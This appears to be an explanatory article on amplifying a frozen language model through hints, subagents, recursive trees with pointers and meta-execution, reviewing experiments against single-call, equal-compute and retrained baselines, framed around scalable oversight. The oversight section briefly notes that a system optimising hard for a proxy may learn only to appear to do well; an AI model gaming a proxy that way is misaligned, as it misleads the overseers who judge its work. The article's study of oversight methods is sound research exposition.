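# Amplifying an agent without retraining it: hints, subagents and their limits

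## What does it mean to amplify an agent without retraining it?

Capability amplification means building a more capable agent from a weaker one by running the weaker one many times and combining the results. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described the problem under that name in October 2016. He had earlier called the process "policy amplification" and "bootstrapping", but dropped both names as too broad. At the time, the natural agent to experiment on was a person working for an hour or so. Today it is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and the question is whether many runs of a model, arranged in the right way, can do things that one run can't.

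A policy here is a fixed rule that takes what an agent observes to what it does. For a language model, the policy consists of the weights, the billions of numbers set by training, together with the prompt, the instructions the model runs under. The rule may include some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. But the policy doesn't learn. Answering questions leaves the weights unchanged, which is why people call them frozen. Retraining changes the weights and so produces a different policy. Amplification instead builds a larger system, called the composite, out of many calls to an unchanged policy A. Christiano wrote the composite as A⁺.

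In Christiano's example, A is a question-answering system. Asked whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, A says it doesn't know. A person is then given twenty seconds and access to A. The person asks A how to quantify water-solubility, and A answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much table salt dissolves in a litre, and A answers 360 grams. For sugar, A answers 2 kilograms. The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt, which counts as the answer of A⁺.

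Every fact in the answer came from A. The person showed A how to get from the question to the two measurements, which A had lacked, and compared the two numbers. The choice of measurement affects the result. Grams per litre is the everyday measure, but a chemist who counted in moles would find salt very slightly ahead, so the verdict depends on how one reads A's reply to the opening question.

Christiano's definition makes it hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the agent A, because the person implementing A⁺ may also think about the problem and use any other available tool. Even if A always outputs nothing, A⁺ is still much better than A, because the person does all the work. Most experiments on language models test a narrower version, in which another copy of the model or a short program coordinates the runs of A. Any improvement must then come from the extra runs and how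 someone arranged them.

### What counts as better

Christiano called one policy at least as good as another if we are at least as happy with it in any situation we think might arise in practice. Amplification succeeds when the amplified agent A⁺ is strictly better than the original agent A, usually meaning that A⁺ is at least as good in all of these situations and preferable in at least one.

Under this definition, a composite that solves a thousand new problems but fails one that A used to get right is neither better nor worse than A, because the two are not comparable. The salt example shows how easily this could happen. If A had given 200 grams as the figure for sugar, the composite would have answered that salt is more soluble, and most people would have preferred the original "I don't know". One reader of the proposal suggested a weaker standard that compares the two policies on average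 over the situations we expect. Nearly all the experiments on language models measure accuracy averaged over a set of test questions, which is close to this weaker standard, so a clear win on a benchmark doesn't show that the composite is better in the strict sense.

The definition puts almost no limit on time or computation, though, because "better" refers only to the quality of what the system does. Christiano imagined an agent that takes one second per episode and allowed the composite a whole day, which is 86,400 times as long. He also said that A⁺ would use a huge amount of computation.

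### Why oversight researchers wanted it

The tolerance for waste makes sense because amplification is meant to help train AI systems, and training requires somebody to be able to tell how well the system is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a city's transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, which no single person can perform or understand well enough to judge. The usual fallback is to measure something easier, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system that optimises hard for such a proxy may learn only to appear to do well. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the network example to describe an alternative. A person can't defend the whole network, but can divide the job into attacks on the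 servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact, and keep dividing until the questions are small enough to answer, such as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. If a weak agent that we trust can combine such pieces into a sound verdict on the whole, we can use that verdict to define good behaviour for a stronger system, or to judge whether the stronger system has behaved well.

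Developers can then repeat the process, training a stronger agent on the composite's answers and amplifying that one in turn. Christiano had sketched this in December 2014, writing that a weak agent which thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself, which can then oversee one smarter still. Researchers still pursue this goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" for a broader family of methods, in which an AI system helps to expose the reasons behind its own outputs so that its overseers can understand them before approving or rejecting them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. The plan also requires the weak agent to be trustworthy, yet nobody has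 verified the alignment of the AI systems that would do the overseeing, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies as a core research gap.

### Three comparisons

Whether a composite counts as more capable depends largely on what it is compared with. Three baselines are common, and a composite can do better than one of them and worse than another.

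The easiest baseline to beat is a single call to the same agent. Comparing against it shows whether using the extra computation this way helps at all. Christiano's definition calls for this comparison, and for oversight it may be enough. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the collaboration needn't be efficient, because the composite's answers are still worth learning from even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one. But beating this baseline is only weak evidence that the arrangement was a good one, since the composite in this example had ten times the computation, which could have been used in many other ways.

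For that question the right opponent is one agent with the same computation to spend. It can use the allowance to think for longer, or to attempt the problem several times and take a vote. (Strictly speaking, a vote over several runs is itself a composite, just a very plain one. Researchers usually put it on the single-agent side because no run reads what another run wrote.) Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, writes the relation between the two comparisons as an identity. Let p_A be the accuracy of a system of communicating copies, p_G the accuracy of a single call, and f(B) the best accuracy that runs without communication could reach on the system's budget B. Then

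p_A − p_G = [p_A − f(B)] + [f(B) − p_G]

The difference f(B) − p_G is the gain from the extra computation without any coordination, and p_A − f(B) is the gain that coordination adds. The second difference can be negative.

Debate scored lower than a majority vote in results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined. Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single call averaged 0.670 and a debate among five copies averaged 0.715. A majority vote over the debaters' opening answers, given before any of them had read the others, averaged 0.747. The vote also takes less compute, because it uses only the opening answers from the debate.

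Among the published comparisons in the audit that include both a single call and repeated sampling as baselines, communicating copies beat the single call 123 times, but in 53 of those cases the lead disappeared against repeated sampling. This shouldn't be read as a general failure rate, because most of the 53 leads over a single call were small enough to have been noise, and six of the nine studies in the audit were themselves sceptical audits.

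"Equal compute" also needs a definition. Compute can be measured in tokens (word fragments) produced while reasoning, all tokens, money, elapsed time, independent attempts, or calls to outside tools, and no two designs will match on all of these at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi handles this with a one-sided rule. A baseline that does as well with no more resources is enough to show that coordination gained nothing, but coordination can be credited with a gain only if the baseline it beat used at least as many resources.

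There is a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do well on these terms. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the fact that the messages M passing between copies derive from the full context C, which a single agent could read for itself. Processing can lose information about the right answer Y but can't create any, so

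I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. An agent that made perfect use of C could therefore never do worse than one working from the messages. The crux is the word "perfect". Real models use long or cluttered contexts badly, and Tran and Kiela accept that a well-designed division of labour may then come out ahead. The inequality concerns an ideal reader with unlimited time to think. It doesn't tell us which of two limited systems will do better for the same money, and only experiments can.

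The last comparison is with a retrained version of the agent, to see whether changing the weights would give the same improvement and which method is cheaper. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) makes this comparison using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. With its weights frozen, the model repeatedly rewrites its answer from a random point onwards, and a program keeps or discards each rewrite largely according to how probable the model rates the resulting text. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this procedure raised the model's score from 0.496 to 0.748. A version retrained by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for correct answers) on problems of the same kind scored 0.785. On programming exercises, which the retraining hadn't covered, the frozen model scored 0.573 with the procedure, and the retrained model scored 0.537.

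Those figures somewhat overstate the benefit of extra computation. Karan and Du also tried turning down the randomness in an ordinary single run, and that alone raised the model's score on MATH500 from 0.496 to 0.690. The rewriting added about six more points but used nearly nine times as many tokens. Unlike the reinforcement learning, though, it didn't need an answer key. This matters for oversight, where the tasks of interest are those nobody has the answers to. Retraining can't work on those tasks without a training signal, which Christiano hoped the composite would supply.

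The two routes also differ in when they use computation. Retraining takes a large amount once, whereas a composite uses more on every question. In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen model with its retrained version under 24 different ways of generating answers. With one, two or four attempts per problem, the frozen model never matched the retrained one. With eight attempts it matched it under two of the 24 settings, and with sixteen under 13. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. This measure, called coverage or pass@k, is generous unless somebody can pick out the correct attempt.

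Amplification can also be used on a retrained model, though it seems to help less. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a follow-up to Karan and Du's work, found a smaller improvement in a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for comparing such different kinds of gains. This unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is how much the original training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques surveyed matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. However, the survey also included light fine-tuning, so not all of those gains came from models with frozen weights.

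## Can an agent improve its answers by writing itself a hint?

The smallest composite Christiano proposed uses the agent twice per step. He called it preprocessing and offered it as a warm-up for more elaborate schemes. One instance of the agent, the leader, stays in place for the whole task and gives every answer. Each time the leader has something new to respond to, the scheme runs as follows:

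1. A program starts a fresh copy of the agent.
2. The program shows the copy the new observation and asks for a hint that would help another copy respond to it.
3. The copy writes the hint, and the program deletes the copy.
4. The leader reads the observation, the hint and a note that a copy of itself prepared the hint. Then it acts.

For a language model answering a single question, this takes two calls. The first asks a copy of the model for a hint, and the second gives the leader the question and the hint, but nothing else the copy worked out. In a longer task, the copy also starts each step without the leader's memory of earlier observations, so its hint may suit a different point in the task.

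Christiano hoped that the composite would be smarter than the agent alone because it has twice as long to think. He thought that even if the copy had nothing very helpful to offer, it shouldn't be hard to write a hint that is better than nothing.

That last step is doubtful. It would hold if the leader could recognise and ignore bad hints, but the leader is the same agent as the copy, so a wrong approach that looked right to the copy will probably look right to the leader too. An empty hint would be fairly safe, but the copy would have to know that it had nothing to offer. Under Christiano's strict definition of "better", a single good answer spoiled by a hint disqualifies the composite.

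### Does a hint contain anything new?

A more basic objection would rule out any gain at all. The copy sees only the question. It also draws on the knowledge in its weights, but the leader has the same weights. So the leader could in principle have worked out for itself anything the hint reveals about the answer. If X is the question, H the hint and Y the correct answer, then

I(Y; X, H) = I(Y; X)

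which means that the question and the hint together reveal exactly as much about the answer as the question alone. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the rule behind Tran and Kiela's argument about messages between copies. The leader still has the original question, so it loses nothing by reading the hint, but it gains no information either.

The equation is correct, but mutual information doesn't measure how much work it takes to find an answer. A mathematics problem already determines its answer, so by this measure a proof adds no information about the answer, even though people learn from proofs.

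Someone checking whether 5,183 is prime by dividing it by each prime in turn has to reach 71, the 20th prime, before finding a divisor. Someone given the hint that 5,183 is one less than 72 squared can quickly see that it equals 71 × 73. The hint follows from the number and adds no information about it, but whoever wrote the hint had already done the hard part.

An agent with limited computation can therefore gain from a hint, because the hint saves the results of work it has already done. This matters especially for language models, which do a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token they produce. On a question that needs many steps, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a relevant hint as one that raises the model's own probability of producing a correct solution. That probability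 can rise even if an ideal reader would learn nothing from the hint, because it depends on what this particular model can do with the text.

This reply explains how a hint could help, but not why it should come from a separate copy. A single run can store its work in the same way by reasoning at length before answering, as current reasoning models already do, so a separate hint has to offer something more. It might give the leader the copy's conclusion without its false starts, or several hints might lead separate attempts to try different approaches.

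### When does a hint pay for itself?

Here is an invented example. An agent has a 20% chance of solving each task in some set. Of the hints it writes, 30% are good and lift its chance of success to 60%. The other 70% are bad and cut it to 10%. With a hint, its overall chance is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

So hinting raises success from 20% to 25%, even though seven hints in ten do harm. But it takes two calls. The agent could have used them to attempt the task twice, and with a perfect verifier to pick out a correct attempt whenever there is one, its chance would be

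1 − 0.8² = 0.36

Hinting does better than a single call but worse than two plain attempts. More than 20% of the hints must be good for hinting to beat a single call, and more than 52% for it to beat two attempts.

The second comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. Without a verifier, picking one of the two attempts at random succeeds only 20% of the time, so the hint does better. The calculation also assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If the agent always fails on the same 80% of tasks, a second attempt adds nothing, however good the verifier. A hint may also take much less compute than an attempt, since naming a theorem takes a few words and a full solution takes hundreds. If hints take almost no compute, the fair comparison is between two plain attempts and two attempts with a separate hint each. The hinted pair then succeeds about 44% of the time, compared with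 36% for the plain pair.

Handa and colleagues derive a general condition for one hinted attempt to beat one plain attempt. Let p be the plain success rate, R the chance that the hint is relevant, and k the factor by which a relevant hint multiplies success (the smallest such factor, if they differ). Let B be the chance that the agent writes an irrelevant hint and succeeds anyway. Hinting helps if

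(kR − 1)p + B > 0

In the invented example, k is 3, R is 0.3, p is 0.2 and B is 0.07. The left side is −0.02 + 0.07 = 0.05, the gain of five percentage points. The first term is negative, so the whole gain comes from tasks the agent solved despite a bad hint. Handa and colleagues found that such recoveries are rare in practice. If the agent had failed every task after a bad hint, its success rate with hinting would have been 18%, lower than without it.

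### Has the hint writer seen the answer?

Much of the published work on hints doesn't test Christiano's scheme, because the hint writer has seen the solution. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) give the model the question and the correct answer, ask it to explain why the answer is right, and then ask it to reduce the explanation to a general cue. They describe these hints as self-generated, which makes the method sound like preprocessing. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, have the model compress a reference solution into a hint. In *Teach to Learn* (2026), the model writes hints from the reference solution for questions it has just failed.

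All of these methods use hints to help with training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, since no attempt earns a reward. A hint lets some attempts succeed, and the training program can then adjust the weights. At test time the model gets no hint, so any improvement comes from retraining.

A hint is answer-blind if the writer worked from the question alone, and answer-informed if the writer also had the solution or the final answer. An answer-blind hint can contain only work the agent has done, while an answer-informed hint can contain work that somebody else did and that the agent may be unable to do. So only answer-blind hints amplify the agent, and only they could help with the tasks that matter for oversight, where nobody has the answer yet.

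An informed hint, written with access to the answer, can still pass on information from it even if the final answer is hidden. Chen and colleagues found that trained models did worse the more of the answer their hints revealed, so they kept the hints abstract. But a hint that names the right theorem out of a dozen plausible ones may settle the hardest part of the problem without stating any numbers. Selection can also add information from the answer key. If a researcher keeps only the hints that led to correct answers, those hints contain such information even though their writer never saw the key.

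Hossain, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HintMR*, make it possible to see how much this matters, because they tried both kinds of hint on the same mathematics problems. Their method gives hints one at a time. The solver reads a hint, writes some reasoning, reads the next hint and carries on from there. In the main experiments GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, wrote the hints with the worked solution to each test problem in view, and human experts then checked and rewrote them. For AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, GPT-5.2 had only the final answers. Hossain and colleagues also tried hints from a small model that they hadn't trained for the job. For one of the solvers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the hint writer appears to have been the same model, which makes this the nearest thing to a direct test of preprocessing. These are the numbers of problems it solved:

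| Problem set | No hint | Hints from the untrained small model | Answer-informed hints from GPT-5.2 | Majority vote of eight plain attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath (75) | 33 | 32 | 52 | 36 |
| MATH-500 sample (74) | 48 | 51 | 61 | 52 |
| AIME 2024 (29) | 6 | 8 | 20 | 6 |
| AIME 2025 (15) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total (193) | 89 | 92 | 136 | 96 |

The model solved three more problems out of 193 with its own hints, which could easily be luck. It solved 47 more with the answer-informed hints. Those hints helped little on AIME 2025, where GPT-5.2 had no worked solutions to draw on. Fifteen problems are too few to prove anything, but the result is consistent with most of the benefit coming from the solutions.

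Hossain and colleagues report that hints from GPT-5.2 were more accurate than majority voting and used far fewer tokens. Majority voting used about eight times as many tokens as a single attempt. It was slightly more accurate than hints from the untrained model, though the gain may not have been worth the extra tokens.

The other solvers did worse with the untrained model's hints than with none. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct fell from 97 problems to 74, a distilled Llama model from 72 to 65, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning from 60 to 59. So hints can hurt, at least when they come from a different model. The procedure may have caused some of the damage, because after the first step the solver works from its notes and the next hint without rereading the problem. But the same procedure worked well when the hints were good.

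### Using hints to try different approaches

The best evidence for answer-blind hints comes from Handa and colleagues, who use them to vary a model's solution attempts. They ask the model to name one theorem or concept that might help with a problem, without solving it. They then show it the list so far and ask for a different one, repeating this until the list reaches a set length or the model has no more to add. A program divides 100 solution attempts equally among the concepts, and the model is given the problem and one concept for each attempt. The same model writes the hints and the solutions, without retraining and from the question alone, so the method counts as amplification.

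One of the paper's examples suggests why listing concepts first might help. The problem asks for the largest value of an expression in two variables. In 1,000 plain attempts, the model used the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means 892 times, which consistently led it to a wrong answer. These attempts were far from independent, so repeating them mostly added little. When the model had to list concepts first, it used that inequality in only 77 of 1,000 attempts.

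A model that answers directly still picks an approach, and it picks each one with a certain frequency. If it proposed hints with the same frequencies, and followed a hint just as it would follow an approach it had picked itself, hinting would leave its success rate unchanged. Hints help by shifting attempts towards better approaches, or by spreading attempts across different approaches when a verifier can identify one that succeeds.

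Handa and colleagues measured coverage with 50 attempts per problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, coverage rose from 85.7% to 90.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 71.8% to 80.8% for Phi-4-mini. For Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model, it rose from 83.5% to 94.5% on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and from 33.2% to 43.5% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics and science problems.

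Gemma's biggest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, where coverage rose from 70.2% to 92.4%. This gain deserves the least weight because the questions are multiple choice with four options, so someone who guessed at random 50 times would almost certainly pick the right answer at least once. More varied answers will raise coverage on such a test even if the reasoning hasn't improved.

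Hints also lowered some scores. Qwen2.5-3B did worse with them on HumanEval, apparently because of the hints it wrote. It came up with only 1.13 distinct concepts per exercise, compared with 7.58 for Llama-3.2-3B, so nearly all of Qwen's attempts followed the same idea. When Handa and colleagues gave Qwen the concepts that Llama had written, its coverage rose to 83.5%, 3.65 points above plain sampling. Qwen's coverage also fell from 98.9% to 95.7% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge where it's hard to say what a useful concept would be.

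Two choices in the experiment favor the method. First, for the main results, Handa and colleagues used the number of concepts that worked best on each benchmark. More concepts help at first, but beyond some point each gets too few attempts. Second, they measured coverage, which assumes a perfect verifier. When they took a majority vote instead, average accuracy across eight pairings of a model with a benchmark rose only from 32.8% to 35.9%. Hints raised accuracy in three pairings, made no difference in one and lowered it in four. The average rose because of two large gains, including one from 20.1% to 45.1% for Llama on HumanEval. On MATH, the same model fell from 50.4% to 43.4%. Trying many approaches makes it more likely that one attempt is right, but it can also split the vote.

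### How good do the writer and the reader have to be?

If weak hint writers are the problem, a stronger one should help. Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLAD* before doing any training. They had Qwen3 models attempt mathematics problems, then asked o4-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, to read the attempts and summarise the useful ideas and common mistakes. A solver received the summary along with the problem. To check that the summaries didn't simply contain the answers, they gave a model the summaries without the problems, and it got nothing right in 16 tries.

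Most combinations of writer, hint length and solver still gained nothing on GSM8K and GSMPlus, two sets of school-level word problems. Hints helped when o4-mini wrote long ones and the solver followed instructions well enough to use them. Short hints were too vague. For a problem about a train passing a man running beside the track, one short hint was to consider the difference between their speeds and how it relates to the time the train takes to pass, which any solver able to do the problem already knows. The longer hints gave a procedure and a small worked example.

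Even the successes in this test don't fit Christiano's scheme, because the writer was a stronger model than the solver and had several attempts to learn from. The same goes for a broader test on 37 classification tasks in areas such as law, health and web security, in which o4-mini wrote ten hints per task for GPT-4o-mini. Average accuracy rose from 50% to 68%, though accuracy fell on six of the tasks. Qu and colleagues also report a figure of 80%, but they got it by picking the hint with the highest test accuracy for each task, which requires the answer key.

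Qu and colleagues' best-known result without a retrained solver comes from ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. On 90 of these puzzles, hints raised the success rate of a single attempt by Qwen3-4B from 14% to 18%. Qwen3-4B's weights stayed frozen, but the result doesn't show amplification without retraining, because the hints came from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned, starting from human notes on similar puzzles. The notes also gave the combined system knowledge that the solver may not have had.

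The ARC results suggest that good hints can help more than extra attempts. One hinted attempt solved 18.0% of the puzzles, while two plain attempts solved 17.5%, counting a puzzle as solved if either attempt was right. Eight hinted attempts solved 30.2%, while sixteen plain ones solved 24.7%. So hints would have been a better use of compute than extra attempts even if writing each hint took as much compute as a full attempt, leaving aside the compute used to train the hint writer.

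A hint is also riskier when the solver is already good at the task. Before further training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 86.4% on AMC 2023, a relatively easy mathematics competition. With hints it averaged 78.0%, and even with the best of four hints for each problem it reached 84.5%. On the harder AIME 2025, hints raised its average from 33.8% to 36.3%. Qu and colleagues don't identify the writer of these hints, but the pattern is consistent with the fact that a solver that succeeds 86% of the time can gain at most 14 points from perfect hints and can lose far more from bad ones.

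Following a hint may be partly a separate skill from solving the problem. *Teach to Learn* compared the weight changes that would make a model better at solving problems with a hint to those that would make it better without one, and the two often pointed in almost unrelated directions. A fixed model may therefore be able to solve a problem but make poor use of advice about it. Preprocessing relies on the leader doing both.

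Qu and colleagues' short hints were useless, but longer hints don't reliably help either. *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which answers fairly directly, the opening of a solution attempt by its sibling Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons at length. It then added the rest of the attempt one passage at a time, checking after each addition whether the Instruct model could solve the problem. The Instruct model solved 36% to 50% of these competition problems without help, and another 23% to 33% with a partial hint.

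The model sometimes solved a problem with a shorter hint and failed with a longer one. Only 25% to 32% of problems, once solved, stayed solved as more passages were added. Some of these failures are probably chance, since a model that samples its answers can fail on a prompt it has just solved. Fan and colleagues think that later passages also introduced distractions. Of the problems that the model solved only with a hint, 90% needed no more than the first 25 passages.

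## How do the schemes that let an agent question copies of itself work?

The hint scheme leaves the leader no choices. It gets one piece of advice, from one copy, in reply to a request that never varies. Christiano's second scheme lets the leader decide what to ask, which agent to ask and when to stop. The leader can:

- create a new agent, which runs the same policy and has seen nothing yet
- copy an existing agent, along with everything that agent has seen
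- send a question to any of these agents and read the reply
- announce its final action, which the program then carries out.

The agents that the leader creates or copies are its subagents. Each has an ID, so the leader can question it again. The hint scheme is the special case in which the leader creates one subagent and asks it once for a useful hint.

Later questions can now depend on earlier answers. In the salt and sugar example, nobody could ask for the two measurements before finding out what to measure. A person supplied the sequence of questions in that example, but here the leader has to come up with it.

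A new agent starts without preconceptions, but the leader must include all the background in the question. A copy already has the background, along with any mistaken assumptions. Current tools offer both. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, distinguishes an ordinary subagent, which starts fresh, from a "fork", which inherits everything. It recommends ordinary subagents for independent judgement and forks for continuing a line of reasoning without cluttering the original conversation.

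The scheme still has two limits. Subagents can't create subagents of their own, so each has to answer its question alone. The leader also has to write every question and read every reply in full.

### Longer chains and deeper trees

One way to get more work out of copies with little time each is to run them in sequence. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* calls this iteration. Ought, a non-profit that studied how to break reasoning into small steps, imagined a worker H with 15 minutes for each call. H was a person, but a language model could take the same role. With three calls, the scheme is

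f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost call runs first. Its worker gets the task x, the number of calls still to come (2) and empty notes. The second worker gets the task, the number 1 and the first worker's notes. The third gets the number 0 and the second worker's notes, and its reply is the answer.

The total thinking time now has no limit, but the notes have to stay short, because a worker with fifteen minutes who needs five to read them and five to update them has only five left for the problem. Anything the worker understood but didn't write down is lost.

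Notes can save a lot of repeated work, though. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that translate a branch of mathematical physics into proofs a computer can check. One agent searches a library of existing proofs for useful results and leaves a memo. A later agent starts from the memo instead of repeating the search.

Recursion lets every agent create subagents, whereas previously only the leader could. Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" Each instance has a workspace that shows its question, the sub-questions it has asked so far and their answers. The top instance splits 351 into 300 + 50 + 1 and asks subagents for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019. It can work out 1 × 5019 itself, and then asks another subagent to add the three products.

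| Instance | Question it receives | What else it sees | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 351 × 5019 | The three questions and replies below | 1,761,669 |
| First subagent | 300 × 5019 | Its own sub-questions, if any | 1,505,700 |
| Second subagent | 50 × 5019 | Its own sub-questions, if any | 250,950 |
| Third subagent | 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019 | Its own sub-questions, if any | 1,761,669 |

The first subagent isn't told that 300 × 5019 is part of a larger multiplication. If that product is still too hard, it can ask another instance for 3 × 5019, receive 15,057 and add two zeros. The top instance receives only the result, 1,505,700. Together, the instances can multiply a three-digit number by a four-digit one without any of them having to multiply by more than one digit.

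Without a limit on calls, the tree becomes HCH, the idealised arrangement of "humans consulting HCH". Real trees need a limit because they grow quickly. If every instance asks three questions, a tree with ten levels below the top contains 88,573 instances.

With human workers, time is a problem too. If the top worker's 15 minutes kept running, the whole tree would have to finish within them, which would defeat the purpose, but if the clock stopped, the worker could keep thinking while waiting. Ought preferred to stop the clock and have a different person, who would see only the workspace, take over when the answer arrived. Language models avoid this problem because a model computes nothing while it waits, and a program can save the text it has seen and resume from there.

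### Why sorting a long list needs pointers

Recursion alone doesn't help when the input is too large for one agent. Suppose the task is to sort a list of a million numbers. A person reading one number per second would need more than eleven days just to read the list. A language model reads much faster, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so some lists will be too long for it.

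Splitting the job doesn't avoid this problem. The top instance would handle more text than a single agent working alone, because it would have to read the list, write out the two halves for its subagents, read the sorted halves and write out the result.

A pointer avoids this by standing in for the data. In Ought's version, an instance asked to multiply 300 by 5019 might see only "What is #1 × #2?" It can view #2, which reveals 5019. It can also pass #1 on in a sub-question, such as "Is #1 equal to 1?", without viewing the number. A long list becomes a chain where each view reveals one number and a pointer to the rest.

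A tree of agents can then use merge sort, a standard method that halves a list, sorts each half and merges the results. An instance asked to sort #1 proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether #1 contains fewer than two numbers. If so, the list is already in order, and the instance replies with #1.
2. Otherwise, it asks a subagent to divide #1 into two lists of nearly equal length and gets back the pointers #2 and #3.
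3. It asks one subagent to sort #2 and another to sort #3, and gets back #4 and #5.
4. It asks a subagent to merge #4 and #5 into one ordered list, gets back #6 and replies with that.

The top instance can sort a million numbers this way while looking at no more than two of them. A merging instance needs to look only at the first number in each list. It picks the smaller one, asks another subagent to merge what remains, and returns the chosen number followed by the subagent's result. Dividing a list works similarly, with each instance dealing out two numbers and passing on the rest.

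Sorting a million numbers takes about 20 rounds of halving, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and merging takes up to about 20 million comparisons. This is a very inefficient way to sort a list, but an agent can do every step if it can compare two numbers and follow the procedure.

Pointers also make it easier to reuse work. If an instance chooses its next step without viewing #1, the choice can't depend on what #1 contains. Ought therefore suggests storing the choice and repeating it whenever the same question comes up about different data. For example, the steps for finding the length of a list are the same for every list that isn't empty.

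A pointer can also refer to an agent. Say @1 is an agent that has seen nothing. An instance asks it how big an American football field is, and gets back the answer and a new pointer, @2, to the version of the agent that remembers the exchange. The instance can then ask @2 "What about a soccer field?", which @1 would lack the context to understand. Instances can include such pointers in their messages, for example to have two agents debate a question while a third lists their arguments. Christiano noted that agents could build a data structure out of other agents and pass on a pointer to its root, so a short message can convey any amount of information.

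### Shared memory and programs

Using agents to make 20 million comparisons is wasteful when a laptop can sort the same list in about a second. In the last of Christiano's 2016 schemes, "universal amplification", agents can run programs on a large external memory. The scaffold writes each observation to this memory and tells the leader only where to find it. Any agent can then write a program, have the scaffold run it and see the result. Instead of writing out its final action, the leader can name a program whose output will be the action. So both the input and the output can be longer than an instance could read or write.

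One agent now sorts the million numbers by writing a few lines of code. Subagents remain useful for questions that call for judgement. In Christiano's example, the leader gives a subagent a pointer to an array and asks whether it can distinguish the array from random bytes. The subagent might run some statistical tests, look at the results and decide what to try next.

Running programs makes the tree faster and more reliable, but doesn't extend what it can compute in principle, since recursion with pointers is already computationally universal. A more recent scaffold design, Recursive Language Models, similarly stores the input outside the model and lets the model examine it by writing code.

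### Meta-execution: asking what should happen next

If any agent can run any program on shared memory, one agent may change data that another is still using. Christiano's later proposal, meta-execution, keeps the pointers but prevents any stored data from being changed. It also changes the question the agent is asked.

Meta-execution uses a tree of agents to work out each decision that the leader has so far made for itself. The tree starts from a message such as "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?" Each agent can view what is behind a pointer, create another agent, send an agent a message and see its reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked. It sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Each agent sees only a few messages at a time, even if the tree is enormous.

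Pointers can hide even the wording of the original task. Ought describes a case where an instance receives a pointer to "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Viewing #2 reveals two more pointers, to the word's first letter and its remaining letters, and only the next view reveals an R. An instance might be able to choose a sensible next step without reading the whole question.

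The tree's reply may also consist mostly of pointers, so the program has to extract an action from it. The program asks what text the agent should output, then what the first character is, then what number represents that character in a standard code. It can keep breaking the questions down until only yes-or-no questions remain. It also asks what state the agent should end up in, which lets the composite carry information from one observation to the next.

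All this multiplies the work. If ordinary recursion takes 1,000 decisions and each decision now takes 1,000 calls, the total is a million calls. One reader, Donovan, suggested that recursion and pointers mainly supply the capability, while the extra level of indirection mainly makes the system harder to attack. This fits Ought's argument that data that would make a person malfunction if read whole might be harmless in small pieces.

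Messages and agents never change in meta-execution. An instance that asks for a sorted version of list #1 gets a pointer to a new list, and #1 stays as it was. If agent A answers a question, the program keeps A and adds a second agent, A′, which remembers the exchange. The next question can go to either of them.

Christiano wanted stored data to be unchangeable because an agent that can change it also has to know when it should. Suppose one subagent has to count the numbers in a list and another has to produce a version without duplicates. If the second deletes the duplicates from the original list, the first may report the wrong count, even though both did what they were asked. Programmers prevent such accidents by agreeing on who may change what, but these agreements differ between programs, and an agent with a fixed policy would need to know the right ones from the start. If nothing can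 change, the agent only has to judge what would make a reply accurate and helpful.

Some actions, such as sending an email, change the outside world and can't be undone. For these actions, Ought considered a pointer that an instance can't copy and that stops working after one use, so that two instances can't send conflicting messages to the same person. Coding agents also work on files that change. In the tensor network project, some subagents edit the project's files directly, and the leader chooses which files each subagent may edit.

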